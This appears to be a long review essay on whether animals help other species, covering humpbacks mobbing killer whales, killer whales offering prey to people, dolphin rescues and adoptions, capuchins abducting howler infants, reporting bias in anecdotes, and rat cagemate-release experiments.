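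Killer whales usually made a kill even when humpbacks confronted them. Of the 44 attacks on other species with a recorded outcome, 36 ended in a kill, and in the other eight the victim escaped or probably did. None of the seven attacked humpbacks with a known fate died, although the collection also includes two unconfirmed reports of killer whales killing a young humpback.

These numbers don't show how much the humpbacks' help achieved. Humpbacks are much harder to kill than sea lions, with or without help, and no deaths in seven cases is compatible with a true death rate of up to about a third. For the other species, Pitman and colleagues had no comparison with attacks that no humpback approached, so we don't know how often the prey would have escaped anyway. In at least five of the 13 fatal attacks on seals and sea lions that humpbacks were seen to approach, the victim was probably dead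 before they arrived.

The tally also counts encounters rather than individual animals. In one encounter, a humpback held a Weddell seal on its chest, but Pitman and colleagues list the encounter as a kill because the killer whales took three Weddell seals during it. The Weddell seal they list as a probable escape comes from a different encounter.

Individual accounts give better evidence that humpbacks sometimes change the outcome of an attack. One observer saw no humpbacks while travelling a long way to watch killer whales attack a gray whale and her calf. Then one arrived trumpeting, others followed until there were at least five, and the mother and calf escaped. The observer could not tell whether the humpbacks had come out of curiosity, playfulness or benevolence.

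One male humpback attended killer whale attacks on Steller sea lions in Icy Strait, Alaska, in September 1988 and again in September 2003. This suggests a lasting habit, but it is only one case, and a whale that feeds in the same waters for decades has many chances to meet killer whales. The 15 humpbacks of known sex that approached or interacted with mammal-eating killer whales included both males and females.

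In about a dozen of the records, a single humpback attended an attack on another species, which counts against display as the explanation. One of these humpbacks made what the observer called a "big fuss" among 16 killer whales that were killing a Steller sea lion. Other humpbacks may have been within earshot, though, so display remains possible.

### Answering the killers' calls

Mammal-eating killer whales are mostly silent while they search, presumably because their prey hear well. Once they have found an animal, they often start calling and may continue during the attack and after the kill. According to Pitman and colleagues, these calls attract the humpbacks.

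The distances are good evidence that humpbacks find attacks by sound, because they cannot see an attack a kilometre away. On two occasions observers with underwater microphones recorded the killer whales calling before any humpback arrived. Mammal-eating and fish-eating killer whales also have different calls, which humpbacks could use to tell them apart. An alarm call from the victim is a less likely cue. A humpback alarm call, if one exists, would explain why humpbacks come to help each other, but not why they come when the victim is a sea lion or a sunfish. Humpbacks that arrive later may instead be following the loud bellows that other humpbacks make around killer whales.

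The humpbacks' apparent preference for mammal-eating killer whales is weaker evidence than it seems. Pitman and colleagues classed killer whales as mammal-eaters if, among other criteria, they were seen attacking a marine mammal, so a group seen killing a sea lion would almost certainly have been classed that way. The records also leave out any humpbacks that heard an attack and kept feeding or swam away.

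Pitman and colleagues interpret much of what the humpbacks did on arrival as mobbing, as small birds do to owls. They counted an interaction as mobbing if humpbacks approached mammal-eating killer whales and charged or chased them, bellowed, or slapped or slashed with their flippers or tails. By this definition, humpbacks mobbed killer whales in at least 31 of 56 interactions with attacking groups. The usual milder alternative is predator inspection, in which an animal approaches a predator and watches it from a safe distance.

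Mobbing can benefit the mobber by showing a predator that it has lost the advantage of surprise, by alerting relatives and by driving the predator away. The mobber is usually smaller than the predator, although elephants mob lions, which can kill elephant calves but seldom threaten healthy adults. Killer whales pose a similar threat to humpbacks. Humpbacks also have unusual weapons in their flippers, which can be five metres long, weigh more than a ton and carry sharp barnacles along the front edge. Some larger whales are not known to approach killer whales deliberately, so size alone does not explain the behaviour.

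On this account, mobbing evolved because it protects humpback calves, and the help for seals is a by-product. The calves may be relatives of the whales that come, or the young of long-standing associates who might return the favour. This explains well why humpbacks approach attacking killer whales. It also fits the fact that the humpbacks used the same slaps, slashes and bellows whether killer whales were threatening them, another humpback or a different species.

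### Why some whales stay

According to Pitman and colleagues, humpbacks always acted aggressively when the victim was another humpback, though there were only a handful of such cases. When the victim was another species, such as a sea lion, some humpbacks moved away, some stayed at the edge as if curious, and some confronted the killer whales. The difference suggests that humpbacks notice what the victim is, or at least respond to something that differs between the two situations. This makes it harder to argue that the ones that stay have simply mistaken the victim for a humpback calf.

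The longest encounter took place in Monterey Bay in May 2012, when killer whales attacked a gray whale and her calf. Two humpbacks were already there, and at least 14 more joined them. According to Hakai Magazine's *Killer Whales Are Bullies, and Humpbacks Are Bouncers*, the calf was dead within 45 minutes and its mother left soon afterwards, but the humpbacks kept harassing the killer whales for hours. Alisa Schulman-Janiger, one of Pitman's co-authors, told Bittel (2016), in *Why Humpback Whales Protect Other Animals From Killer Whales*, that one humpback stayed within a body length of the carcass, facing it, and slashed with its tail whenever a killer whale came to feed. Thick swarms of krill, which humpbacks eat, were nearby.

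Chavez (2025), in *Humpback whales rush to stop hungry orcas from hunting in CA*, describes a similar event in the same bay on 5 October 2025. According to a whale-watching company, at least four humpbacks tried to disrupt a sea lion hunt by killer whales. When the hunt succeeded, the humpbacks tried to stop the killer whales from eating, then gave up.

Curiosity could explain the whales that watched from the edge, as several observers suggested. There may have been many such whales, since observers recorded mobbing in only a little over half of the interactions with attacking groups. But curiosity is a poor explanation for a whale that charges killer whales or slashes at them for hours. It also doesn't easily explain the two occasions when mothers with calves joined other humpbacks at an attack on a sea lion, because the mothers were bringing their calves, the animals most at risk, towards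 the predator.

Hostility to killer whales explains more of the records, and it might keep humpback calves safer whatever animal is being attacked. A hostile humpback would have reason to keep harassing killer whales after their victim died and to disrupt their meal. Hostility also fits a case in which three humpbacks harassed killer whales for at least 36 minutes over a sunfish, which doesn't look like a calf and presumably doesn't cry like one. In an account from Hawaii quoted by Pitman and colleagues, a humpback charged into five false killer whales that were quietly sharing a fish and scattered them "like bowling pins", though there was nobody to rescue. False killer whales are a smaller relative of killer whales and have reportedly killed a humpback calf in Hawaii.

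Nobody has shown that the harassment protects calves. To show this, researchers would have to find out whether killer whales hunt less, or lose fewer hours to humpbacks, after they move elsewhere. Even if the harassment does protect calves, free-riding would remain a problem, because humpbacks that took no part would benefit too.

A simpler possibility is that the humpback stays because it is still responding to the killer whales' calls. If killer whales call both during an attack and after a kill, the humpback would have the same reason to be aggressive an hour later as when it arrived. It would not need to care about the victim or have any plan for the killer whales.

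The evidence that humpbacks act out of concern comes from a few encounters in which they seemed to protect a particular animal. The seal on the whale's chest is the strongest example. Humpbacks do much the same for their own young. In one account, a mother under attack lifted her calf out of the water on her back and head, and in another, a mother and her companion partly raised a calf with their flippers. The resemblance is some evidence for a caregiving instinct, which could involve real concern for the seal. But one case cannot show how often this happens, and hostility to killer whales explains the hours humpbacks spent beside a dead gray whale calf at least as well as concern does.

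Lori Marino, an expert on whale and dolphin intelligence, argues more generally in Bittel's article that humpbacks could be acting out of concern. She points to their sophisticated thinking, problem-solving and communication as signs of a general intelligence "capable of empathic responses". She may be right, but a capacity for empathy doesn't show that empathy motivated a particular intervention, or explain why some humpbacks intervene and others leave. Pitman thinks biologists should first look for some benefit to the animal itself.

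Personal history might explain some of the variation. Schulman-Janiger told Bittel that many of the humpbacks that interfere have scars from killer whale attacks, perhaps from when they were calves. But 20% to 40% of humpbacks in some populations have such scars, so this is weak evidence until someone compares scarring rates between whales that interfere and whales that don't.

### What the witnesses could see

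Observers often described the humpbacks' purpose as well as their movements, with words such as "protective" and "rescue attempt". But in four of the accounts, observers suggested that the humpbacks were trying to injure or kill the victim.

Scientists disagreed about what a video of three humpbacks at a Steller sea lion kill showed. According to the original account, the humpbacks slapped their tails on or near the sea lion 15 times and hit it at least ten times. After reviewing the footage, Pitman concluded that they swatted only when killer whales passed close by, and that there was no confirmed contact with the carcass. Four of his 13 co-authors on the study watched the same footage and thought the humpbacks were trying to hit the sea lion.

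In a similar scene, another observer first thought that a humpback swimming beside a sea lion was slashing at it with its flippers, always a moment too late. The observer later realised that the killer whales were following just behind the sea lion, so the blows might have been well timed and meant for them. None of the accounts includes a confirmed strike on a killer whale, so even the claim that humpbacks aim at the killer whales is partly an interpretation.

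If trained observers cannot agree from a video whether a whale is attacking a sea lion or defending it, a passenger's impression that the whale was concerned is weak evidence of its motive. The direction and distance a whale travels are more reliable evidence, because observers can record them without guessing what it wanted.

According to Baleines en direct's *A rare behaviour that remains unexplained*, Bertie Gregory filmed humpbacks in Antarctica in 2023 that put themselves between killer whales and a seal until the killer whales fled. The footage adds a clear example of a successful intervention, but like the older records, it shows only what some humpbacks do at an attack and not how many others stayed away.

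### Playing killer whale calls to humpbacks

Researchers can partly solve this problem by playing recorded calls to whales they are already following, because they then also see the whales that leave. Pitman and colleagues suggest using playback to find out why humpbacks respond so differently from one attack to the next. They suspect that killer whales may sometimes fall silent when humpbacks approach, which would remove the cue and might keep the humpbacks from interfering. An experimenter could test the effect of silence by playing attack calls to a humpback and, once it started to approach, either continuing or stopping them. If the calls guide the whale, it should lose interest or lose its way more often when they stop.

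Playback experiments in Norwegian waters do not support a simple rule that humpbacks swim towards attack calls. Curé, Sivle and colleagues (2015), in *Predator sound playbacks reveal strong avoidance responses in a fight strategist baleen*, tagged eight humpbacks off Spitsbergen in summer. They placed an underwater loudspeaker about 800 metres away and played 15 minutes of calls from mammal-eating killer whales that were attacking and feeding. All seven whales whose course they could measure turned away. The five that had been feeding stopped, but a control noise did not stop any of the four whales that were feeding before it played. Whales with young calves made sharp turns as they fled, perhaps to avoid detection or to locate the sound.

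Benti, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Indication that the behavioural responses of humpback whales to killer whale sounds*, analysed these experiments together with new ones from Norwegian fjords in winter. They also played humpbacks the calls of local killer whales feeding on herring, which the humpbacks there eat too.

| Calls played | Place and season | Whales that approached | Whales that avoided |
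|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal-eaters | Offshore, summer | 1 | 7 |
| Mammal-eaters | Fjords, winter | 2 | 2 |
| Herring-eaters | Fjords, winter | 5 | 1 |

The single approach in summer is doubtful. That whale had been diving deeply before the playback and then stayed at the surface in the same area, which counted as a strong approach under the scoring method. The overall difference between the three conditions is statistically significant at the usual threshold without this whale (*p* = 0.018), but not with it (*p* = 0.075).

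Benti and colleagues think humpbacks took the calls of herring-eating killer whales as a sign of food. A humpback that hurries towards killer whales may therefore be coming to feed. That can't be the reason at a sea lion kill, because humpbacks don't eat sea lions, but it could be elsewhere.

The results weaken the idea that humpbacks everywhere approach attack calls, but they don't rule out that response in the whales from the field records. The mammal-eaters' calls came from the North Pacific, so Norwegian humpbacks had probably never heard them. The summer whales had also been through an earlier experiment with naval sonar, which may have made them more nervous. And Pitman and colleagues had no records of humpbacks approaching mammal-eaters in the Northeast Atlantic. Humpbacks may learn how to treat killer whales from experience or from one another, so the response could differ between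 oceans.

Distance and timing may also matter. A sudden burst of calls from a few hundred metres away might signal to a humpback that it could be the next victim. Curé and colleagues point out that a whale may avoid killer whales that have not yet noticed it but still fight if they attack.

Repeating the experiment would be most useful in Monterey Bay or southeast Alaska, where people have often seen humpbacks approach killer whales. With no killer whales or seal near the loudspeaker, a humpback that came and kept bellowing and slashing at the water would be responding to the calls alone. If humpbacks came but soon left, something else about a real attack must keep them there, and researchers could then try to find out whether it is the killer whales or the victim.

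## Case reports of rescues, gifts, adoptions and an abduction

Killer whales, the attackers in the humpback records, appear generous in another collection of eyewitness accounts. *Testing the Waters* (Towers, Visser and Prigollini, 2025) describes 34 cases from 2004 to 2024 in which wild killer whales offered prey or other items to people. The people were on boats in 21 cases, in the water in 11 and on shore in two.

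Jared Towers, who runs the research group Bay Cetology in British Columbia, had seen it twice. In 2015 a young female opened her mouth in front of his underwater camera and let out a dead seabird. She hung in the water for a few seconds while the bird floated up, then swallowed it. In 2018 another whale dropped a freshly killed seal beside his boat, circled while it sank for 10 or 15 seconds, and picked it up again.

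A case counted only if the whale had come to the people. According to Global News' *‘These weren’t mistakes’*, this meant that nobody had approached within 50 metres of the whale in the previous five minutes. Benningfield adds in *Sharing Orcas* that the whale had to be close when it let go of the item and had to wait for a response before taking it back.

The whales waited in 33 of the 34 cases, which Towers sees as proof that they had not dropped their food by accident. But if waiting was a condition for inclusion, the figure is weak evidence of this, because the collection would have excluded any whale that accidentally dropped a fish near a boat and grabbed it again.

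Whales of both sexes and all ages made the offers. The items came from 18 species: six fishes, five mammals, three invertebrates, two birds, a reptile and a seaweed (Towers, *New publication*, a notice to other marine mammal researchers). People took the item only four times, and in three of those cases they put it back in the water (Ronald, *Orcas are bringing humans gifts of food*). Some whales then offered it again. Whales repeated an offer on seven occasions (Bell, 2025, *Orcas sharing prey with humans may be their way of learning*).

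### Were the killer whales being generous?

Towers and his co-authors suggest that the offerings may be "interspecific generalized altruism", which Smithsonian magazine's *Orcas Appear to Be Sharing Their Prey With Humans* explains as concern for the well-being of members of another species.

The offerings hardly qualify as biological altruism, because the people gained almost nothing and the whales lost little except time, usually no more than 30 seconds. According to ZME Science, the whales took the item back in 76% of cases. The offerings were not rescues either, since nobody was in distress. They could be psychologically altruistic if the whales wanted the people to have the food, but some of the items, including a sea star, a jellyfish and a strand of seaweed, would be odd things to feed anyone.

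Play is another possible motive, and 38% of the cases seemed to include some. Towers and colleagues doubt it was the main one, because adults made offers as well as the young, who play more. Killer whales also tend to play after they have eaten, but about half the items offered were whole, and their play usually lasts longer than these encounters did.

Killer whales often kill more than they can eat at once, and they can't store the rest. Towers gave this surplus as one of several reasons for the behaviour in the Miami Herald's *Orcas seen giving food to humans, study says*. It helps explain why a whale loses so little by offering food. But the whales usually recovered the food and often then shared it with other whales, so much of it was still worth having. A whale could also drop unwanted food without carrying it to a boat and watching the passengers.

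Exploration explains why the whales watched, why they repeated their offers, and even why they offered seaweed, since a curious whale can learn something from a person's reaction to any object. Towers told Ronald that exploring and learning about people may be the main immediate cause. Towers and colleagues do not rule out a darker form of curiosity, because captive killer whales have used dead prey as bait to lure other animals within reach. But there is no record of a wild killer whale killing a person, and none of the 34 offers is known to have ended in an attack.

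Spillover may explain why the whales explore by offering food. Killer whales share prey with one another, and the whale intelligence expert Lori Marino told ZME Science that they are "spreading that goodwill to another species". None of the cases involved whales that eat only fish, although some fish-eaters are very familiar with people. In Live Science's *Wild orcas offer humans food*, the killer whale researcher Erich Hoyt says that whales that hunt mammals, sharks and other large prey share their catches much more often. Spillover predicts that these whales would be the ones to offer food, but so does surplus, because large prey leaves more leftovers.

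The whales were therefore most likely exploring, using a habit they already had from feeding one another. Bell quotes a stronger claim from the paper, that the behaviour "has been selected for in this species". Thirty-four cases in 20 years cannot support that, especially as several of the whales came from the same families. Selection may well have favoured sharing food within the group, but nobody has shown that whales leave more offspring by offering food to people.

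### Two famous rescues

In March 2008 a pygmy sperm whale and her calf stranded at Mahia Beach, on the east coast of New Zealand's North Island. Marks (2008), in *Save the whales*, describes how Malcolm Smith of the Department of Conservation and other rescuers spent an hour and a half trying to refloat them, but the whales kept stranding on a sandbar just offshore. Smith was thinking about putting them down when a bottlenose dolphin known locally as Moko swam up and pushed in between the rescuers and the whales. The whales followed Moko about 200 metres along the beach, then through a narrow channel to the open sea. Smith told the NZ Herald that Moko had them moving within about a minute.

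Several people saw this happen, so there is little reason to doubt it. But it is an inference that Moko heard the whales' distress calls, understood their difficulty and meant to lead them out. Smith thought it quite possible that Moko had heard them calling, but said he did not know what the animals had communicated. It also isn't certain that the whales survived. Nobody at Mahia saw them again, but that would be expected whether they escaped or died at sea. According to Smith, pygmy sperm whales that people refloat generally strand again and die.

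Moko's other habits suggest a simpler explanation. The Department of Conservation's *Moko the bottlenose dolphin* describes him as a solitary male (newspapers in 2008 called him "she"). He played in the surf with swimmers, went up to boats for a pat and pushed kayaks around with his snout. A dolphin like that would probably have investigated two whales off his beach whether or not they were in trouble. The whales may then have saved themselves by following him. Smith told Reuters that the whales' attitude clearly changed when the dolphin arrived (*Dolphin saves two whales stuck on New Zealand beach*, Mail & Guardian, 2008). Moko went straight back to playing with people afterwards.

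In July 2009 Moko kept a swimmer from returning to shore, according to a Department of Conservation statement in Scoop's *Give Moko Space* (2009). Unable to get back on her own, the woman clung to a buoy for some time before rescuers reached her. Moko may have treated her much as he had treated the whales, getting close and steering where they went. This rescued the whales, which needed to go out to sea, but put the woman in danger because she needed to get back to shore.

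Sociability fits both events better than concern does, although Moko may also have responded to the whales' calls. He was not a dependable rescuer. The Otago Daily Times' *Moko fails to show stranded whale way to safety* reports that another pygmy sperm whale stranded at Mahia and died while he was busy with swimmers. Smith guessed that the whale had "snuck in the back", so Moko may not have noticed it.

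The other famous rescue took place at Brookfield Zoo, near Chicago, on 16 August 1996, when a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure and the fall knocked him out. Gallegos (2016), in *A Brookfield Zoo Gorilla Cradled An Injured Child In 1996*, recounts how an eight-year-old gorilla called Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him and brought him to the zoo staff, with her own 17-month-old infant on her back the whole time.

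According to The Seattle Times' *Gentle Binti Just Did What Gorillas Do* (1996), Binti's mother had rejected her, and people raised her with a bottle and a sling, much like a human baby. When she became pregnant, trainers gave her a gorilla doll to practise on and rewarded any nurturing behaviour. After the boy fell, the keepers signalled to all seven gorillas to leave, and Binti carried him to the door she normally used.

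The signal explains where she went, and her upbringing and training help explain how she handled him, but they don't fully explain why she picked him up. Melinda Pruett-Jones, the zoo's curator of primates, called her "very instinctively maternal". Another primatologist, Kenneth Gould, thought one should expect gentle curiosity from a gorilla meeting a stranger. H. Lyn Miles, who had taught an orangutan to sign, thought gorillas could feel empathy. Experts also told the newspaper that things might have gone differently if the boy had been screaming or running about.

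Spillover from infant care explains Binti's behavior well, as long as it includes care that people had taught her. Trainers had rewarded her for carrying a small, limp object shaped like a primate, and the boy who landed in front of her was also small and limp. She may also have felt something for him, but her behavior can be explained without that. Because of her training, her case is a poor test of whether animals help without being rewarded.

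### Adoption, abduction and how to tell them apart

Adoptions are much better evidence than rescues because observers can study them for months or years, whereas a rescue is over in minutes.

In 2014 researchers at Rangiroa Atoll in French Polynesia noticed a bottlenose dolphin caring for two calves. One was presumably her own. The other, a male about a month old, had a short, blunt beak, and the team eventually identified him as a melon-headed whale, a related species from a different genus (Tennenhouse, 2019). He learned to behave like a bottlenose dolphin, and the association lasted more than three years. According to ScienceAlert, this could have been a burden on the mother and her own calf, because bottlenose dolphins bear one calf at a time and look after it for up to six years.

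In *New paper on cross-genus adoptions in delphinids*, Carzon and her colleagues dismiss kinship as an explanation. They also think it unlikely that the dolphin was practising for motherhood, because she was already a mother. They point instead to her personality, her inexperience with a first calf, and the persistence of the adopted calf. On this account, her caregiving instinct was misdirected at a calf that wasn't hers, and the calf helped sustain it by repeatedly seeking her out. The adoption continued after her own calf disappeared.

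A case from Japan supports the idea that this instinct is not very selective. *A wild Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin adopts a socially and genetically distant neonate* describes a young female near Mikura Island who took up a calf of her own species after its mother died. Observers saw the pair together on 18 days in 2012, with milk leaking from the female while the calf swam in the suckling position. Five years of records showed no significant kinship or social tie between her and the dead mother. If dolphins sometimes adopt unrelated calves of their own species, adopting a calf of a similar species may not be very different.

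Even the Rangiroa case is incomplete. Researchers first noticed the calf when he was already with the dolphin, so they could not tell from that sighting how he had lost his mother. This matters because dolphins sometimes take calves. According to Divernet's *How a melonhead became a bottlenose* (2019), observers regularly note "kidnappings" of other species' calves, though these are usually short-lived. The calf's fate is also unknown, but Picher-Labrie (2019) reports that he had injuries when last seen.

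Adoption across genera seems to be very rare in the wild. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review of peaceful contact between groups, mentions only one other report, in which wild capuchin monkeys raised a baby marmoset. Researchers in Panama were thinking of that case when they saw what looked like another.

White-faced capuchins on the island of Jicarón use stones to crack nuts and shellfish, and researchers have filmed them with motion-triggered cameras since 2017. In 2022 the doctoral researcher Zoë Goldsborough found footage of a young male with an infant howler monkey on his back. She searched tens of thousands of images and found four different infants, nearly always with the same male, whom she named Joker. "At first, we thought it could be adoption," she says in the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers* (2025).

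Anyone who had seen only one of those clips could easily have taken it for adoption. The infants clung to the back or belly of Joker, the capuchin, while he travelled or cracked nuts, and he did not attack them. Gizmodo describes his handling of them as remarkably gentle. But it bothered the researchers from early on that Joker was male, because females do nearly all the adopting in other animals.

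After a gap of five months, the cameras recorded more infants, and Joker was no longer the only carrier. Goldsborough and her colleagues eventually counted five young males carrying at least 11 infants over 15 months. The infants were all less than four weeks old, and the males kept them for up to nine days. The cameras also recorded howler parents calling from nearby trees. The capuchins appear to have taken the infants from living parents, although the researchers inferred this without seeing how the males got them.

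The male capuchins had no milk, and four of the 11 infant howlers are known to have died, presumably of malnourishment. The researchers suspect that none survived. Smithsonian magazine's *Monkey-Nappers! A Group of Capuchin Monkeys Caught on Camera* reports that each of the four clung to a male until it was too weak, and that the male then often carried it in his hand for a while longer. In three cases the male kept the body for at least a day. Popular Science's *Capuchin monkeys kidnap baby howler monkeys, shocking scientists* reports that the capuchins also prevented infants from escaping.

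Hidden self-interest does not explain the behaviour well. The males did not eat the infants or play with them, and they got no extra attention from the group while carrying one. Goldsborough, Crofoot and their colleagues call the behaviour a social tradition in their 2025 paper, *Rise and Spread of a Social Tradition of Interspecies Abduction*. Joker apparently started it and the other males copied him. Crofoot suspects boredom, since the island has no predators and few competitors, and the capuchins that use stone tools there are also all male. The order in which the males took up the behaviour is good evidence of copying, but boredom is more of a guess.

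This evidence doesn't explain why Joker picked up the first infant. He may have been curious, or a small animal within reach may have triggered something like the response that led a dolphin to raise a melon-headed whale. If it was that response, a caregiving instinct led to the infants' deaths. When caregiving spills over to another species, the helper gives the other animal some or all of the care that suits its own young, and a male that can carry an infant but not feed it may do it more harm than one that ignores it.

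Other brief sightings have the same ambiguity. *Agonistic interactions initiated by adult bottlenose dolphins on Antillean manatee calves* (Ramos, Galves and colleagues, 2024) describes ten cases from Belize. In one, dolphins spent 15 minutes rubbing against a manatee calf and apparently pushing it to the surface, as they might do for a weak calf of their own. In another, dolphins harassed a presumed mother, lifted her calf and swam away with it. One dolphin then swam quietly beside the calf for several minutes, and a witness who left at that point could have reported a dolphin looking after a baby manatee. Minutes later, a dolphin rammed the calf out of the water into the mangroves and bit it repeatedly. Rescuers took the calf in, but it died 13 days later of an undetermined cause. Of 13 orphaned calves whose photographs the researchers could check, four had dolphin tooth marks.

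Baumgartner, Selbmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions Between Killer Whales (Orcinus orca) and Neonate Long‐Finned Pilot Whales*, describe two sightings of a newborn pilot whale among killer whales off Iceland, one lasting nearly three hours and the other about 50 minutes. The calves swam close beside the adults, and a killer whale lifted one out of the water. Researchers had interpreted a similar 21-minute sighting in 2021 as probable care. But killer whales in the North Pacific also carry porpoises on their backs and swim beside them while harassing them to death. Baumgartner and colleagues could not tell whether the Icelandic whales were caring for the calves, playing with them or practising their hunting. In the second case the calf had gone by the next morning. They conclude that understanding such an event would require seeing all of it, from the calf's separation from its group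 to its release or death.

### The encounters nobody hears about

People have long told stories of dolphins that pushed drowning swimmers to shore. We would hear the same stories if dolphins just liked pushing swimmers, in no particular direction. Swimmers who were pushed to shore would say that a dolphin had saved them, while those pushed the other way would drown and nobody would learn that a dolphin had been involved. We know about the woman at Mahia only because there was a buoy to hold on to.

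Animal victims cannot tell their stories, so reports must come from witnesses, who are more likely to mention a dolphin that leads two whales out to sea than one that swims past them. Invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 1 in 100 encounters between a strong animal and a weak one in trouble ends in help, and that witnesses report half of these but only 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Of every 100,000 encounters, 1,000 would end in help and produce 500 reports, while the other 99,000 would produce 99. About 83% of the reports would describe help, even though it happened in only 1% of encounters.

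Newspapers also favor stories of rescue. Readers of *Newsweek* voted Binti Jua "Hero of the Year" (DNAinfo, 2016), and reporters told her story again 20 years later when a child fell into a gorilla enclosure in Cincinnati. A dolphin ignoring a stranded whale is not normally news, but the one at Mahia made the paper because he was already famous for helping two other whales.

Estimating how often animals help requires a count of the times they could have helped, and these cases give only hints of that number. Marks estimates that about 30 whales strand at Mahia each year, and according to Project Jonah (2021), a New Zealand whale rescue charity, Moko stayed there for more than two years. If that rate held, some 60 whales stranded in the area during his stay, and in the known accounts he helped two. He was probably out of earshot of many of the others, though nobody recorded where he was, so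 his true rate of help per opportunity could be much higher. Towers told Global News that his two offerings stood out among thousands of encounters with killer whales.

Help can go unreported, just as failures to help can. Towers and colleagues kept only their clearest cases, 34 in all, and think that whales make such offers more often than that. Most of the people who record these offers spend a lot of time studying killer whales, so offers to anyone else may go unrecorded.

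Still, a single good report can establish that a behaviour occurs. Photographs, several witnesses and individually recognisable animals all make a report harder to dismiss. The Rangiroa case showed that a wild dolphin can spend years caring for another species' young. A detailed report can also rule out some explanations, as this one ruled out kinship when the calf turned out to belong to another genus. It can't show how common the behaviour is, and it seldom establishes the motive.

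The Jicarón researchers could go further because their cameras recorded whether or not anything remarkable was happening. The footage included five earlier years with no howler-carrying, so they could tell roughly when the habit began and follow it from one male to the next. It also included the infants that died, whereas a visitor who saw Joker carrying a baby on an ordinary afternoon would have thought he was being kind to it.

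## Laboratory experiments on empathy and helping in animals

Experimenters control when an animal gets the chance to help, so they can count refusals as well as rescues, which observers in the wild can rarely do. They can also change one thing at a time, such as who is in trouble or what the helper gains. In most of their work on rescue, experimenters test whether empathy moves animals to help, and most of this work uses rats.

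### How another animal's distress could lead to help

In 2002 Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed a mechanism for empathy called the perception–action model. In this model, an animal that has been frightened keeps a representation of that state, including what its body felt and did. When it later attends to a frightened companion, what it perceives activates the same representation, and it becomes somewhat frightened too, without having to reason about the companion's mind. The model predicts stronger responses to familiar companions and to kinds of distress the observer has experienced, because the observer has more experience to draw on.

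This explains emotional contagion, but contagion alone may not lead to help. *Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011) points out that an animal overwhelmed by another's distress may freeze. *Why help others?*, a 2023 review, concludes that moderate distress can promote helping in rodents and young children. Even then, the helper may only want to end its own discomfort, whereas concern is directed at the other animal's welfare.

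Understanding another's state is a third ability, and it can occur without contagion. Newen's example is an anaesthetist who notices a patient's fear and calms the patient without becoming afraid. Contagion can also occur with little or no understanding, as when a newborn cries on hearing another baby cry.

De Waal and Preston arranged these abilities in layers like a Russian doll, with emotional contagion at the core, concern for others around it, and perspective-taking and help suited to the other's need in the outer layer. If they are right, an animal that gives such help should also be able to take another's perspective. Newen objects that rats free trapped companions, although there is almost no evidence that rats can take another's perspective.

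Newen's alternative scores each species from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. Each score is the average of the ratings for several abilities, which are rated as absent (0), weakly present (2) or strongly present (4). Rats get 2.0 for registering others' feelings, 1.2 for registering their situation, 0.4 for perspective-taking, 3.2 for flexible behaviour and 2.4 for social coordination, while adult humans get 4 on all five. Newen concludes that rats are capable of a limited kind of empathy.

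The profile clarifies what researchers disagree about, but the numbers are rough. A low score can mean that rats lack an ability or that nobody has found a good way to test for it. A profile also describes what a species can do, but a rat that can register distress might still open a door for some other reason.

### Rats that free their cagemates

In the best-known experiment, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put a rat in an arena where its cagemate was shut in a narrow tube called a restrainer. Only the free rat could open the door, by tipping it over with some force, and nobody had taught it how. The rats had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway and the trapped rat got out.

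By the last days, 23 of 30 free rats were regularly opening the restrainer door, usually within minutes. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control conditions, where the restrainer was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty while a cagemate sat behind a perforated screen. The rats took about a week to learn, and by then they no longer froze when the door fell. All six females learned, but only 17 of the 24 males did.

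So the free rats were responding to the trapped companion, not just playing with a door. The control with the screen also shows that a nearby cagemate was not enough to make them open an empty restrainer. But in the main condition, opening the door also gave the free rat a companion for the rest of the session.

Another group of rats had two restrainers in the arena, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally quickly. They could have eaten all the chocolate before freeing the cagemate, but in about half of the trials the cagemate got some of it. The rats that opened the restrainers ate 3.5 chips on average, compared with 4.8 for rats whose second restrainer was empty. Freeing a companion therefore seems to have been worth about as much to them as chocolate, though this doesn't show whether they valued the companion's relief or its company.

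Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, avoided the slow learning by first training 14 rats to open the door for food. Twelve freed a cagemate on the first trial. The rats opened the door more slowly for a cagemate than for food, but faster than when the restrainer was empty. They still opened the empty restrainer about 71% of the time. The rats had been hungry during the food trials but not when their cagemate was trapped, so the comparison doesn't show whether rats generally prefer food to companions. Critics of the empathy hypothesis sometimes cite this experiment, but Blystad and colleagues say they did not design it to separate empathy from a wish for company.

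### Which strangers rats will free

In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) tested whether rats would also free trapped rats they had never met. The free rats were all white male Sprague-Dawley rats. The trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawley or black-and-white Long-Evans rats, and in the stranger conditions the free rat met a different stranger every day.

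| Strain the free rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Cagemate of its own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Its own | Stranger of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Its own | Stranger of the other strain | 4 of 16 |
| The other, as an adult | Cagemate of the other strain | 5 of 7 |
| The other, for two weeks as an adult | Stranger of the other strain | 8 of 12 |
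| The other, from birth | Stranger of the other strain | 5 of 8 |
| The other, from birth | Stranger of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

Rats mostly freed trapped strangers of a strain they had lived with and left the others in the tube. Two weeks with one Long-Evans cagemate was enough for most of them to free Long-Evans strangers. Rats of another strain that had grown up among Long-Evans rats freed Long-Evans strangers but not members of their own strain.

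That last comparison involves only eight rats in each group. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report a significant difference (*p* = 0.04), but their chi-squared test is unreliable for such small groups, and an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.12. The evidence for an overall effect of familiarity is much stronger. The rows of the table add up to 34 of 47 rats freeing members of a familiar strain, compared with 5 of 24 for an unfamiliar one. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, found that four of seven studies of strain and familiarity reported differences. It also mentions evidence that adolescent rats don't yet favour their own group.

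These results fit spillover well. Wild rats mostly grow up among relatives, so a rule of helping the kind of rat they have lived with would usually benefit kin. The rule depends on familiarity, not genes, so an experimenter can redirect it to strangers of another strain by giving a rat a cagemate of that strain.

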